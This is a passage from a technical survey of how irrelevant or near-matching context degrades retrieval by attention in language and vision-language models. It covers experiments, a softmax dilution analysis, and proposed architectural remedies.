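To find the heads responsible, the researchers trained an on-off switch for each head, searching for a combination that reduced the effect. For questions about capital cities, they identified 36 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, about 3.5% of the total. In one example, the prompt stated that the capital of Germany is Moscow and then asked for the capital of Nigeria. With these heads switched off, "Berlin" fell from second to 53rd among the possible next tokens, and "Moscow" fell from fourth to 68th. The first part of "Abuja" went from about 2.4 times as likely as "Berlin" to about 1,900 times as likely.

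Across all the capital-city questions, switching off the heads brought the distracting tokens close to the ranks they have when the prompt includes no context. It had little effect on other kinds of factual question, so the model was still working. This is causal evidence that the heads carry the distractor's influence, but it doesn't show how, because switching off a head removes both its attention pattern and its values. The heads also differ between types of question, so switching off any single group would not prevent distraction in general.

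### Images that act through the question

Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (*Back to the Question*, 2026) traced how a distractor's influence passes from one group of tokens to another. They asked vision-language models questions about one picture while also showing them up to five irrelevant pictures. For most of the 9,052 questions, they screened out any added picture that could support an answer by itself.

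Across three open models, five distractor images lowered accuracy by an average of 13.3 percentage points. Black images of the same size lowered it by only 3.2 points, so most of the drop came from what the distractors showed rather than from the longer input.

The models differed in how well they could pick out the relevant picture. With five distractors, Qwen2.5-VL chose correctly in 82% to 99% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and LLaVA-OneVision in 26% to 34%. The distractors still lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy even when the relevant picture was identified. Telling the model which picture to use recovered only 2.3 of the 13.1 points it had lost, but removing the other pictures after a correct choice restored its accuracy completely.

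The model produces its answer from the final token, which had little of its attention on images. Five distractors raised that share only from 3.6% to 5.1%. The words of the question had more of their attention on images, 10% to 15%. The relevant image's share of this image attention fell from 57% to 66% with one distractor to between 23% and 39% with five.

To test whether this mattered, Huynh and colleagues blocked particular attention links in layers 9 to 17 of the 28 in Qwen2.5-VL. They tested each intervention on 2,323 cases where the model had answered correctly without distractors but incorrectly with five, and on 4,118 where it had answered correctly both times.

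| Blocked links | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers damaged |
|---|---|---|
| From distractor images to all other tokens | 56% | 5% |
| From distractor images to text | 47% | 5% |
| From all earlier tokens to images | 10% | 57% |
| From distractor images to the final token | 3% | 2% |

This is causal evidence that the distractors did much of their harm through text tokens. In the middle layers, the question's words took in information from the wrong pictures, and the final token then drew on those words. Attention had gone to a distractor, but at an earlier position than the one that gives the answer, so inspecting only the final token would have shown almost nothing unusual.

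Blocking the links to text in every layer repaired 57% of the wrong answers, not much more than the 47% repaired by blocking them in only the nine middle layers. The remaining failures must have other causes, possibly including the longer input. The third block, which follows an earlier proposal for keeping images separate, also cuts images off from the text before them, which may be why it did so much damage. Huynh and colleagues ran these blocking experiments only on Qwen2.5-VL, and a model that often selects the wrong picture may fail for a different reason.

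### Irrelevant clauses in maths problems

When a model reasons in writing, a distractor can also affect the answer through the reasoning text. In *SWEET*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added an irrelevant clause to maths problems without changing the correct answer. For example, a clause in a question about book prices might mention that three of the books have blue covers. Average accuracy across five reasoning models and five problem sets fell from 65.2% to 53.7%.

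To find where the clause had an effect, the researchers fed a model the same written solution twice, once after the original problem and once after the altered one. They then averaged the differences in the residual stream at the points where the model's next-token predictions differed most, which gave them a direction that represents the clause's influence.

Where this direction was most active, the models attended to the clause 1.6 to 3.5 times as strongly as at comparable points in the same solution. Attention to the rest of the problem hardly differed. But this evidence is correlational, and the result partly follows from the method. The direction is derived from the changes that the clause makes, so it should be most active where the model is discussing the clause, and a model has to attend to a clause to discuss it.

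Fu and colleagues also edited the output weights of selected feedforward neurons so that these neurons could no longer add anything along the direction. The share of solutions that repeated wording from the clause fell from 64% to 14%. Averaged over the five models, accuracy on the altered problems rose to 63.5%, while accuracy on the originals stayed at about 65%. The direction therefore helps cause the errors. It is less clear whether attention does too, because the edit leaves the attention heads' parameters unchanged, though it can change the queries and keys that later layers compute.

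Many of the failures may not involve retrieving the wrong item. When the researchers left the models unedited but stopped their reasoning after 4,096 tokens and asked for a final answer, accuracy on the altered problems rose to 62.4%, recovering about three quarters of the loss. Much of the harm therefore seems to come from solutions that run too long, perhaps because the model keeps reconsidering whether the clause matters.

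## How many near-matches does it take to harm retrieval in a long context?

In *The First Drop of Ink*, about ten near-matches among a thousand passages lowered the average accuracy of all four models tested, which date from 2024 and 2025. For three of the four, the first hundred near-matches did more harm than the next nine hundred. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 96% or more on a test with up to a million tokens, but that test has only seven near-matches, far fewer than the hundreds used in the paper.

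### Replacing filler at a fixed length

Ghaffari and colleagues compared different kinds of distractor at one length. Muhan Gao, Zih-Ching Chen and Kuan-Hao Huang, who wrote *The First Drop of Ink*, instead varied the number of near-matches while keeping the length the same. They used four public question sets. Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA ask for single facts, while HotpotQA requires a model to combine several. Each input contained the passage with the answer and some mixture of three kinds of distractor:

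- Filler repeated simple sentences such as "The grass is green. The sky is blue."
- Random passages came from anywhere in Wikipedia.
- Near-matches were Wikipedia passages that a keyword search returned for the question but that did not contain the answer.

Each passage had about 100 to 150 tokens, so an input of 128,000 tokens held roughly 1,000 of them. The researchers replaced filler with near-matches in steps from 0% to 100%, shuffled the passages and asked 200 questions at each step. They repeated this at six lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, and again with random passages in place of the filler. GPT-4o-mini marked the answers. The researchers checked 400 of its decisions by hand and found that it had rejected 17 correct answers.

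To measure how early the harm occurs, they defined the drop ratio:

(accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 10%) / (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 100%)

If every near-match did the same harm, the ratio would be 0.1. On Natural Questions at 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B scored 87.0% with filler only, 72.5% with 10% near-matches and 62.0% with nothing but near-matches. It therefore lost 14.5 of 25 points in the first tenth, a drop ratio of 0.58. (The paper's text assigns this figure to Qwen2.5-7B, but its accuracy tables give that model 0.63.)

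The table averages the four question sets at 128,000 tokens, with filler as the other text.

| Model | No near-matches | 1% (about 10) | 10% (about 100) | 100% (about 1,000) | Drop ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 59.1% | 39.9% | 33.4% | 24.4% | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3% | 82.6% | 70.5% | 65.6% | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.9% | 63.0% | 42.1% | 27.8% | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 94.8% | 91.3% | 87.5% | 78.4% | 0.44 |

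The largest model lost the least, and its losses were spread more evenly. With ten near-matches, that model and Llama-3.1-8B each lost about 3.5 points, only two to three times the sampling error. The other two lost 13 and 19 points.

Part of the early drop could come from the filler. When the filler is one repeated text, the passage with the answer is the only ordinary prose in the input, and adding even a few real passages would make it less conspicuous. But the early drop remained in the version that controls for this by using random passages as filler. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 79.4% with random passages alone, 67.9% with 10% near-matches and 65.6% with 100%.

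Random passages also lowered scores substantially. On HotpotQA at 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B scored 70.0% among filler, 49.0% among random passages and 48.0% among near-matches. Random passages and near-matches were also about equally harmful for Qwen3-Next-80B on these questions. Llama-3.2-1B averaged 59.1% among filler and only 31.9% among random passages, which left little room for near-matches to lower its score further.

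The way the near-matches were found could also make the early drop steeper. Filling a whole input requires about a thousand search results per question, and the lower-ranked ones probably resemble the question less. If the inputs with few near-matches used the top results, the first near-matches added were also the most similar to the question.

### The number matters more than the share

The drop ratio is based on the share of near-matches in the context, and the same share means a different number of passages at different context lengths. At 4,000 tokens, 10% is only about three passages. On Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better with these three near-matches than with none, so its drop ratio is negative.

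The accuracy tables in *The First Drop of Ink* also allow a comparison by number of near-matches. Each row below has about 26 to 33 near-matches, assuming 125 tokens per passage, and the rest is filler. The last three columns show how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost compared with filler alone at the same length, averaged over the four question sets.

| Input length | Share of near-matches | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
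|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 100% | 10.0 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| 8,000 | 40% | 8.8 | 14.8 | 4.6 |
| 16,000 | 20% | 7.8 | 10.9 | 6.5 |
| 32,000 | 10% | 8.8 | 14.8 | 6.0 |
| 64,000 | 5% | 8.1 | 15.9 | 4.0 |
| 128,000 | 3% | 8.3 | 24.6 | 7.0 |

For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-Next-80B, about 30 near-matches did roughly the same harm whether they were the whole input or were scattered among a thousand passages. The weight formula predicts this when filler scores so low that it gets almost no attention weight. Qwen2.5-7B follows the pattern less closely and departs from it at 128,000 tokens, where the same number of near-matches did much more harm. Sampling error is around two points, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

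The harm depends on how hard the near-matches are to reject, as well as how many there are. GPT-4.1 answered 97% of Ghaffari and colleagues' questions correctly even with 299 records in the same format as the target.

### Why the curve bends

Gao and colleagues explain the early drop using the softmax formula. Suppose the target passage competes with N others of similar length. A share p of them are near-matches with margin Δₕ, and the rest are filler with a larger margin Δ_f. Let

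a = N · e^(−Δ_f) and b = N · e^(−Δₕ)

Here a is the competing weight, relative to the target's, if all the others are filler, and b is the competing weight if they are all near-matches. The target's attention weight is then

α(p) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p) · a + p · b) = 1 / (1 + a + p · (b − a))

The original version adds a constant for the question and instructions, which does not affect the argument. N here counts passages because the original counts tokens but leaves out the target's own length, which makes the target's weight too small.

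The denominator, D, grows linearly with p. The slope of the curve is −(b − a)/D², which is negative because b is larger than a. The second derivative is 2(b − a)²/D³, which is positive, so the curve is convex, falling steeply at first and then flattening. Each near-match adds the same amount to D, but this lowers the curve less when D is already large.

The researchers used 50 questions to select the 1% to 2% of heads in Llama-3.1-8B that gave the target passage the highest scores, then measured the margins on another 150 questions. Near-matches scored about 2 to 3 below the target on average, and filler about 7 to 10 below. The average difference between near-matches and filler was the 5.83 mentioned earlier, which makes one near-match count as much as 340 filler passages. If 10% of the distractors are near-matches, they contribute 0.1 × 340 = 34 units of competing weight and the filler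 contributes 0.9, so near-matches supply about 97% of the competing weight.

The difference fell from 8.0 when 1% of the distractors were near-matches to 4.1 when 90% were, so one near-match counted as much as about 2,980 filler passages at 1% and about 60 at 90%. This drop makes the curve bend even more sharply than it would under the formula with fixed margins.

### Accuracy falls more gently than attention

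The table applies the formula to 1,000 passages, with margins of 2.5 for near-matches and 8.33 for filler. Both margins fall within the measured ranges, and the difference between them equals the measured average difference. The last column repeats Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy at 128,000 tokens.

| Near-matches | Target's attention weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 86.3% |
| 10 | 0.49 | 82.6% |
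| 100 | 0.11 | 70.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 65.6% |

Ten near-matches cause 40% of the total loss of attention but only 18% of the total loss of accuracy. With 1,000, the target keeps about 1% of the attention, yet the model still answers two thirds of the questions correctly. It may have learned some of the answers in training, since the questions are about public facts. The competing values may also partly cancel out, which would leave the head's output useful.

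The formula also gives all near-matches one average margin, though their scores vary and a few high-scoring ones can contribute most of the competing weight. Ten near-matches with a margin of 2.5 each contribute a total of 0.8 times the target's weight. If nine have a margin of 3 and one outscores the target by 2, the average margin is still 2.5, but the total is 7.8 times the target's weight. One question may have a near-match this strong among its first ten, while another may have none among its first hundred. Averaging over many such questions would give a smoother decline than the formula predicts for one typical question.

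The margins do not show that attention caused the wrong answers, because Gao and colleagues did not test whether lowering the near-matches' scores in these heads would bring back the right answers. They also chose the heads by their scores before softmax, because some weights in the long inputs were too small for the computer to represent. A head that gives high scores to everything could rank well on this measure without being important for retrieval.

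### Cleaner text or shorter text?

Applications often filter search results before passing them to a model. Filtering removes near-matches and shortens the input, and either change could improve accuracy. Gao and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

In one experiment, the researchers started with a 131,000-token input made up of about 80% near-matches and 20% random passages, then removed near-matches in steps. They started a second input with the opposite mixture and removed random passages at the same pace. Both inputs ended at 27,000 tokens.

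| Input length | Near-matches left when removing near-matches | Near-matches left when removing random passages |
|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 80% | 20% |
| 89,000 | 71% | 29% |
| 47,000 | 44% | 56% |
| 27,000 | 3% | 97% |

Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both cases as the input shrank to 47,000 tokens. Removing near-matches raised accuracy more only below that length. At 125 tokens per passage, the input from which near-matches were removed still had about 165 of them at 47,000 tokens and about six at the end.

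More surprisingly, removing other text from the second input helped as much as removing hundreds of near-matches. This input kept roughly 200 near-matches throughout, so according to the attention formula, removing text that scores much lower should have helped very little. Either long inputs harm these models in ways the formula leaves out, or random passages compete more strongly than filler does. The researchers measured margins for filler but not for random passages, so the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

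In another experiment, they shortened the input from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens while keeping the share of near-matches at 20%, 50% or 80%. Accuracy rose as the input became shorter and was similar for all three shares. The researchers conclude that length matters more than the share of near-matches once an input has many of them. But shortening the input also reduced the number of near-matches, from about 210 to about 43 at the 20% share, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of length.

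Both experiments suggest that a filter must remove nearly all the near-matches before their removal clearly helps, beyond any benefit from shortening the text. The fixed-length results show this more directly. For Llama-3.1-8B at 128,000 tokens, cutting the near-matches from about 1,000 to 100 recovers 5 of the 21 points lost, and cutting them to ten recovers 17.

### A lower temperature made accuracy worse

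If the target outscores every near-match, a lower temperature should increase its share of the attention. Gao and colleagues lowered the temperature of Llama-3.1-8B's softmax from 1 to 0.9 after training and tested the model on Natural Questions with filler. Accuracy fell at every proportion of near-matches they tested.

They suggest that the model had learned to work at a temperature of 1, so the change disrupted its other computations even where it sharpened attention as intended. The possible benefit was also small. With 100 near-matches and the margins used above, a temperature of 0.9 would raise the target's weight only from 0.11 to 0.14. Where a near-match already outscores the target, sharpening increases the near-match's weight relative to the target's. The result is evidence against this simple adjustment, but it does not rule out a temperature that a model learns during training.

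### One distractor and a reasoning model

*Lost in the Noise* tests a wider range of tasks with fewer distractors. Its benchmark, NoisyBench, combines eleven existing datasets that cover answering questions about documents, reasoning, alignment and tool use. Each problem appears in four conditions: alone, with a random document, with an unrelated chat history, and with a near-match that a language model wrote for it. A filter removed distractors that would help answer the problem, which left 2,766 examples in each condition.

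The table shows the plain average of the eleven scores for four of the seven models. All of them write out their reasoning before they answer, and all predate the leading models of late 2026.

| Model | No distractor | Random document | Unrelated chat | Near-match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 57.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 65.6 | 61.0 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 62.7 | 49.0 | 51.4 | 40.3 |
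| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.5 | 36.2 | 37.2 | 26.8 |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80.6%, comes from the DeepSeek model with near-matches. It measures the drop in the harmonic mean, which a single low score can pull down sharply, and this model scored 0.8 on one of the tool tasks. Its plain average fell by 45%.

The losses varied greatly between tasks. With near-matches, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on one set of questions that require several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics. On the same document questions, gpt-oss-120b fell only from 77.0 to 72.4. Many of these tasks do not require finding an item in a text, so the averages measure distraction in general more than failed lookup. The filter's stated purpose was to remove helpful distractors, so a distractor written for a particular problem may still state a false answer. The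 model then faces contradictory evidence, which is harder than ignoring a passage that lacks the answer.

With retrievers and calculators, the models scored higher on the clean problems but lower in all three noisy conditions than they did without tools. The researchers suggest that the models accepted what the tools returned and that early mistakes carried over into later steps.

The study also varied the number of near-matches from zero to ten. The models' uncertainty, measured by how widely they spread probability over possible next tokens, rose steadily with each one added. This does not show that accuracy fell at the same rate, because a less certain model can still give the right answer.

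The researchers gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking simple arithmetic problems with irrelevant numbers added, such as a problem about a cat and a dog that also gives a probability that they have certain weights. The model attended much more to the added text when it answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly. This is only a correlation in one model. As with the irrelevant clauses in maths problems, a model that is already using the added numbers will also attend to them more.

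### Do near-matches do more harm in longer inputs?

In *Context Rot* (2025), Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and members of the Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 families. They inserted distractors on the same topic as the needle and found that a single distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further. Some distractors did more harm than others, and the differences grew as the input became longer.

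This seems to conflict with the comparison by number above, in which about 30 near-matches harmed two of three models by roughly the same amount at every length. The surrounding text may explain the difference. Those inputs used repeated filler, which competes very little, whereas ordinary prose contains more partial matches as it gets longer. The three researchers work for Chroma, which sells a database that supplies models with selected passages, so the company benefits if long inputs prove unreliable, as The Decoder points out. Their results also describe models from mid-2025 and are no longer a guide to current performance.

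### Tests with several needles

Developers now usually report long-context performance on tests whose text contains several needles of the same kind. One common design is RULER, whose 13 tasks cover retrieval, tracing, aggregation and question answering, as Mai and Attia (2025) explain in *HELM Long Context*. RULER's multi-key tasks resemble Enouen and Galhotra's test with similar keys but are easier.

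The other design is MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution). A long synthetic conversation contains several answers to the same request, and the model has to reproduce a particular one. An example from LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* is "Return the 2nd poem about tapirs", where the other poems about tapirs are distractors. In the version with eight matching answers, or "needles", choosing one at random would be right 12.5% of the time.

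Mai and Attia included OpenAI's version of this test in their September 2025 leaderboard, as part of a set chosen partly because it still left room for improvement, but a year later little room remained. The table shows scores on the second version of the test with eight needles, from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model.

| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
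|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 100.0% | 96.3% |

Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the lasting problems with long inputs. The scores are the best each model achieved at any level of reasoning effort, so they measure the whole system, including any text it generates before answering. They do not show that a single attention step now picks the right needle.

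Google reports results on its own version of MRCR, which are not comparable with OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, from July 2026, reports that the model scored 91.8% on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and 54.0% at a million tokens, where two earlier Gemini models had scored about 26%. A month later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* reported 97.0% for the shorter inputs. According to Google, the figure for 128,000 tokens is cumulative, while the one for a million covers only inputs of that full length. The gap between the two scores is therefore not due only to the roughly eightfold difference in length.

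In both versions the number of needles stays at eight while the input grows, so the scores show how length affects a lookup with seven close competitors. They don't provide a curve like the one in *The First Drop of Ink*, where there are hundreds of competitors. Guo and colleagues' conversations with 256 changes to one identifier come closer to testing the effect of the number of competitors, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors on them. But the models had to give the latest value, which they can find by looking near the end, whereas finding the second of eight poems requires keeping track of the order.

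## What makes the lookup harder to mislead?

Several remedies make attention much less sensitive to large amounts of unrelated text. Each changes the temperature, the rule for matching queries with keys, the set of tokens that compete, or the training examples. Researchers have tested few of them against near-matches, and the lookup is still hard to correct when a distractor outscores the target.

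| What changes | Distractors it can help against | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Many low-scoring tokens | Near-matches that tie with or outscore the target |
| Matching rule | Partial matches | Items with identical keys |
| Candidates | Passages unlike the question | Near-matches that pass the filter |
| Training examples | Near-matches like those in training | Unfamiliar kinds of near-match |

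### Adjusting the temperature to the input

A head normally uses the same temperature for every input, however many tokens compete. Veličković and colleagues propose adaptive temperature, which sets it separately for each query. The method first computes the ordinary attention weights and their entropy H, a measure of how widely they are spread. It then divides the scores by

θ = 1 / (−1.791 + 4.917H − 2.3H² + 0.481H³ − 0.037H⁴)

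and applies softmax again. Weights with an entropy of 2, for example, are about as spread out as seven equal weights, and the formula lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.48. It never raises the temperature above 1.

A temperature of zero would put all the weight on the highest-scoring token, even if that token is a distractor. Veličković and colleagues argue that a distractor becomes likely to score highest on large inputs, because sharp attention requires large parameters, which encourage overfitting. They therefore fitted the formula to inputs in which a distractor had the highest score, and looked for the temperature that gave the correct token the most weight.

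Adaptive temperature raised accuracy at finding the highest-priority item in a set from 53.8% to 57.7% with 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% with 16,384. It required no retraining, but it cannot change the order of the scores, which limits the errors it can fix. Adding it to the language model Gemma 2B only after training did not work. That test used algorithm problems written as text, where one number can span several tokens, so a head should not always focus on a single token. Fine-tuning the model with the adjustment in place improved its results on nearly all of 30 algorithms. Sharpening after training also did little for the N-back models and made Llama-3.1-8B worse.

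### Scaling scores with the logarithm of length

A simpler method multiplies every score by a number that grows with the logarithm of the input length n. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) uses the multiplier s · ln n, where s is a learned parameter. Relative to the target, a distractor at margin Δ then contributes

e^(−sΔ · ln n) = n^(−sΔ)

and n of them contribute n^(1 − sΔ). If sΔ is greater than 1, their combined weight shrinks as the input grows.

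The effect on a near-match depends on its margin. The table assumes 10,000 filler tokens at margin 10, one near-match, and s = 0.2. These values give a multiplier of 1.84.

| Near-match's margin | Target's weight without scaling | Target's weight with scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

Scaling removes nearly all the filler's weight in every row but, like any lower temperature, favours a near-match that already outscores the target.

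Needle tests confirm that scaling attention scores helps against filler. The model in *Scalable-Softmax* retrieved needles accurately in inputs about ten times longer than those in training. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) compared unscaled scores, a constant multiplier of 1.5 and a multiplier that grows with the logarithm of position. The constant helped somewhat, and the growing multiplier helped most. *Scale-invariant Attention* (2025) trained models on inputs of 4,000 tokens and tested them on inputs of 64,000. The paper's own method worked at the longer length, as did logarithmic scaling combined with a rotary encoding that leaves the slowest pairs unrotated. Almost all the other methods failed almost completely.

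Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, ran a harder test. Their 600-million-parameter model reads a collection of documents and must return the code of the one that answers a query. They trained it on 256 documents at a time and tested it on up to 10,000 (about a million tokens). For each of 400 queries, the collection included the right document and 24 near-matches that a search had returned.

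With ordinary softmax, the model found the right document for 0.2% of queries from MS MARCO, a set of web search questions. In one layer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew. Logarithmic scaling, together with a filter that limits how many documents some layers attend to, raised the success rate to 20.0%.

The remaining errors probably come more from resemblance than from dilution. A conventional search model built from the same network scored 20.2%, even though it compares the query with each document separately and so has no softmax denominator shared across documents. Some of the near-matches may also have answered the query, which would lower both scores.

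### Zero temperature and exact comparisons

Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, separates three causes of failure on large inputs, which helps explain why sharper attention improves results so little in some tests.

- **Dispersion:** the right item loses weight to a growing number of competitors.
- **Unresolved score gaps:** the scores are too inaccurate to rank items that are nearly equal.
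- **Drift across loops:** when a network applies the same layer repeatedly, small errors in its continuous state accumulate.

Setting the softmax temperature to zero corrects only dispersion, the spread of attention across many tokens. In a card-matching task, trained layers scored 72.0% with 364 cards on the table. The same weights scored 99.8% when Mohsenvand used only the highest-scoring candidates.

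The highest-priority task gave the opposite result. Mohsenvand retrained the softmax network from Veličković and colleagues' experiment and found that its scores depended slightly on each item's class label. The resulting offsets were 0.0019 to 0.006 on a priority scale from 0 to 1. They hardly matter among 16 items, but among 4,096 the expected gap between the two highest priorities is about 0.00024, which is smaller than the offsets. At zero temperature, the network chose correctly in 36.3% of sets of that size. The offsets alone predicted each network's accuracy to within half a percentage point. The retrained networks scored up to 18.5 points below the published results, so they are better evidence of why the errors occur than of the original network's accuracy.

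Drift appeared in depth-first search, a procedure that follows one path through a graph as far as possible before turning back. Near the depths seen in training, the right answer scored about 15 points higher than the best wrong one. Deeper in the graph, the gap fell to between −0.6 and 4.4 points.

Mohsenvand's layer addresses each failure separately. It reads scores at zero temperature and counts ties for the best score. It compares items directly and passes on only whether one count is larger than or equal to another. In every loop, it rebuilds its state from the input and these yes-or-no results, so no continuous error carries over.

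The layer finds the highest-priority item by counting how many others outrank each item and choosing the one with a count of zero. After training on at most 16 items, it was right on at least 99.95% of sets at every size up to 16,384, in all ten training runs. The accuracy of a version trained with a soft count fell to 42% at 4,096 items. The same weights were right on at least 99.96% of sets when read at zero temperature, so this version had learned the correct comparison, and the soft count caused the errors.

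This test includes near-matches, since some priorities are almost equal. But the layer receives those priorities as exact numbers, whereas a language model has to compute its keys from text. Mohsenvand also attached the layer to a language model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on stories about family relations. When the input supplied the relations as a graph, the layer was right on every story with five to ten relations. When the language model had to extract the relations from the text, it made errors that exact comparison did not prevent, and overall accuracy was 64.6%, compared with 33.3% for the model alone.

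The layer also requires a lot of computation. It keeps a state for every pair of items and tests each pair against every possible third item, so its work grows with the cube of the number of items, while the work of ordinary attention grows with the square. A thousand items produce a billion combinations in each loop.

### One match or none

Latest exact match attention uses keys made of plus and minus ones and avoids dispersion by giving partial matches no weight. This rule is hard to train because a small change to a key usually leaves the output unchanged, so it provides no useful gradient.

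Brösamle starts with a softer rule and hardens it during training. The soft rule works backward from the current token. Each earlier token takes this fraction of the attention that remains:

σ(α · (q · k − c))

Here σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With 64 components, an exact match has a dot product of 64 and any other key has at most 62. Training begins with c = 0, which lets partial matches count, then raises c to 63 and finally raises α to 10. A key that does not match then receives at most 0.005% of the remaining attention. To train the components, which are each +1 or −1, the method replaces the gradient of the sign function with that of a smooth curve.

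After training on lists of 8 random pairs, a tiny exact-match model recalled almost every value from lists of 4,096. On natural text, larger exact-match models, with up to 834 million parameters, predicted only about as well as softmax models slightly more than half their size. On a needle test with repetitive filler, the largest exact-match model did worse than a softmax transformer at long distances but better than Gated DeltaNet, a model with a fixed-size memory. Both of those models had received extra training on long inputs, which Brösamle left out for the exact-match model because it made recall worse. About 10% of the exact-match model's heads never found a match.

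Exact matching excludes Anne's extension only if the model gives Anna and Anne different keys. If their keys are identical, the head returns whichever entry came last and loses the other completely. After 16,000 tokens, the 834-million-parameter model had stored about 1,700 different keys per head on average, or about one for every ten tokens. Much of this sharing may be useful, since repeated words often should match, but it shows that binary keys do not automatically keep different items apart.

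The rule can also make the head miss its target, because the head returns nothing if the query differs from the target's key in one component. When one key has several values, the head can return only the latest, which is wrong if the question is about the first. The recall and needle tests contained no deliberately similar keys, so they do not measure how often these errors occur.

### Removing what similar keys share

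*LUCID* (Duvvuri, Patel and colleagues, 2026) keeps softmax but corrects the values for similarity between keys. Suppose an earlier entry has value v₁, a later one has value v₂, and their keys have a similarity of 0.5, where 1 means identical. LUCID replaces v₂ with v₂ − 0.5v₁ before the head takes its weighted average.

If the query exactly matches the later key, softmax might give that entry two thirds of the weight and the earlier one a third. The output is then

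⅓v₁ + ⅔(v₂ − 0.5v₁) = ⅔v₂

and the distractor's value disappears. If the earlier entry is the target, the same calculation gives ½v₁ + ⅓v₂. The target now contributes only 1.5 times as much as the distractor, compared with twice as much under ordinary softmax. In this simple case, the correction helps later items at the expense of earlier ones. If the keys are identical and receive equal weight, only the latest value remains.

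LUCID therefore addresses both near-matches and old values of the same key, at least when the latest entry is the target. Duvvuri and colleagues trained models with about a billion parameters and tested them on up to 128,000 tokens. LUCID improved accuracy by up to 14% on RULER's multi-needle tests. Giving the standard model about 10% more training did not close the gap on multi-key retrieval, where the other needles act as distractors. LUCID added at most 5.5% to training time in the designs they measured. The multi-needle tests are closer to the near-match problem than a single needle in filler text, but they do not vary how similar the keys are.

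### Subtracting one attention map from another

The Differential Transformer, introduced by Ye and colleagues, gives each head two sets of attention weights. *Differential Mamba* (2025) describes its purpose as reducing attention to irrelevant tokens. The head subtracts one set from the other:

weight = α₁ − λ · α₂

where λ controls the strength of the subtraction. Unlike a lower temperature, this can reverse the order of two items. Suppose the first map gives the target 0.40 and a near-match 0.45, while the second gives them 0.10 and 0.40. With λ = 0.5, the results are 0.35 for the target and 0.25 for the near-match.

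This works only if the second map gives the distractor more weight, relative to the correct item, than the first map does. If both maps give the same weights, subtraction shrinks them all by the same factor. *DnA* (2026), a study of vision transformers, found that the two branches of differential attention had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means they point in the same direction. When the branches are this similar, subtraction may remove useful information, according to the paper. In *DnA*'s own design, which uses separate values for each branch, the similarity between branches was 0.32.

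Researchers also disagree about why differential attention helps. Under the original account, the two attention maps contain the same noise, and subtracting one from the other cancels it. *NDT* (2026) proposes instead that the maps specialize in different aspects of the input, and combines them constructively. Veličković and colleagues doubt that subtraction prevents dispersion, because each map has already gone through softmax.

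In later work, *Grouped Differential Attention* (2025) assigns more heads to finding the signal than to estimating the noise. *Integral Transformer* (2025) averages several sets of scores before softmax, on the assumption that noise fluctuates randomly around zero. Averaging should help with a distractor that scores high by chance in one set, but much less with Anne, whose resemblance to Anna is likely to raise the score in every set.

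Duvvuri and colleagues report that LUCID outperformed the Differential Transformer on needle tests, but that comparison does not show how either would respond as a distractor's key moved closer to the target's. The noise-cancelling account also gives no particular reason to expect success with near-matches, because a near-match shares the features that make the target relevant.

### Attention compared with fixed-size memories

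LUCID's correction comes from DeltaNet, which compresses earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory. To store a new value, DeltaNet first reads what the memory returns for that key, then writes only the difference between the two. This can remove an old value that would otherwise interfere with the new one.

In *Attention as Conditioning*, Mu Qiao (2025) tested how well small one-layer models replace old associations. Each model saw a key paired with one value five times and then with another value five times. DeltaNet kept 6.5% of the original association, while softmax attention kept 67.6%. A simpler fixed-size memory, which only adds new associations, kept 68.9%. Replacing old information therefore depends on the update rule, and a fixed-size memory is not enough to ensure it.

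Softmax has an advantage when keys are similar but not identical. In a memory with a linear readout, a key with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the query contributes 90% as much as an exact match. With softmax scores equal to 8 times the cosine, it contributes e^(−0.8), or 45%. At a similarity of 0.5, the figures are 50% and 2%.

Fixed-size memories also have limited capacity. For the simple additive memory with random keys of d components, Qiao proves that the expected squared error after storing n pairs is (n − 1)/d for values of length 1. With 64 components, storing 17 pairs gives an expected squared error of 0.25. The memory can hold many more pairs if the model only has to choose the right value from a known set.

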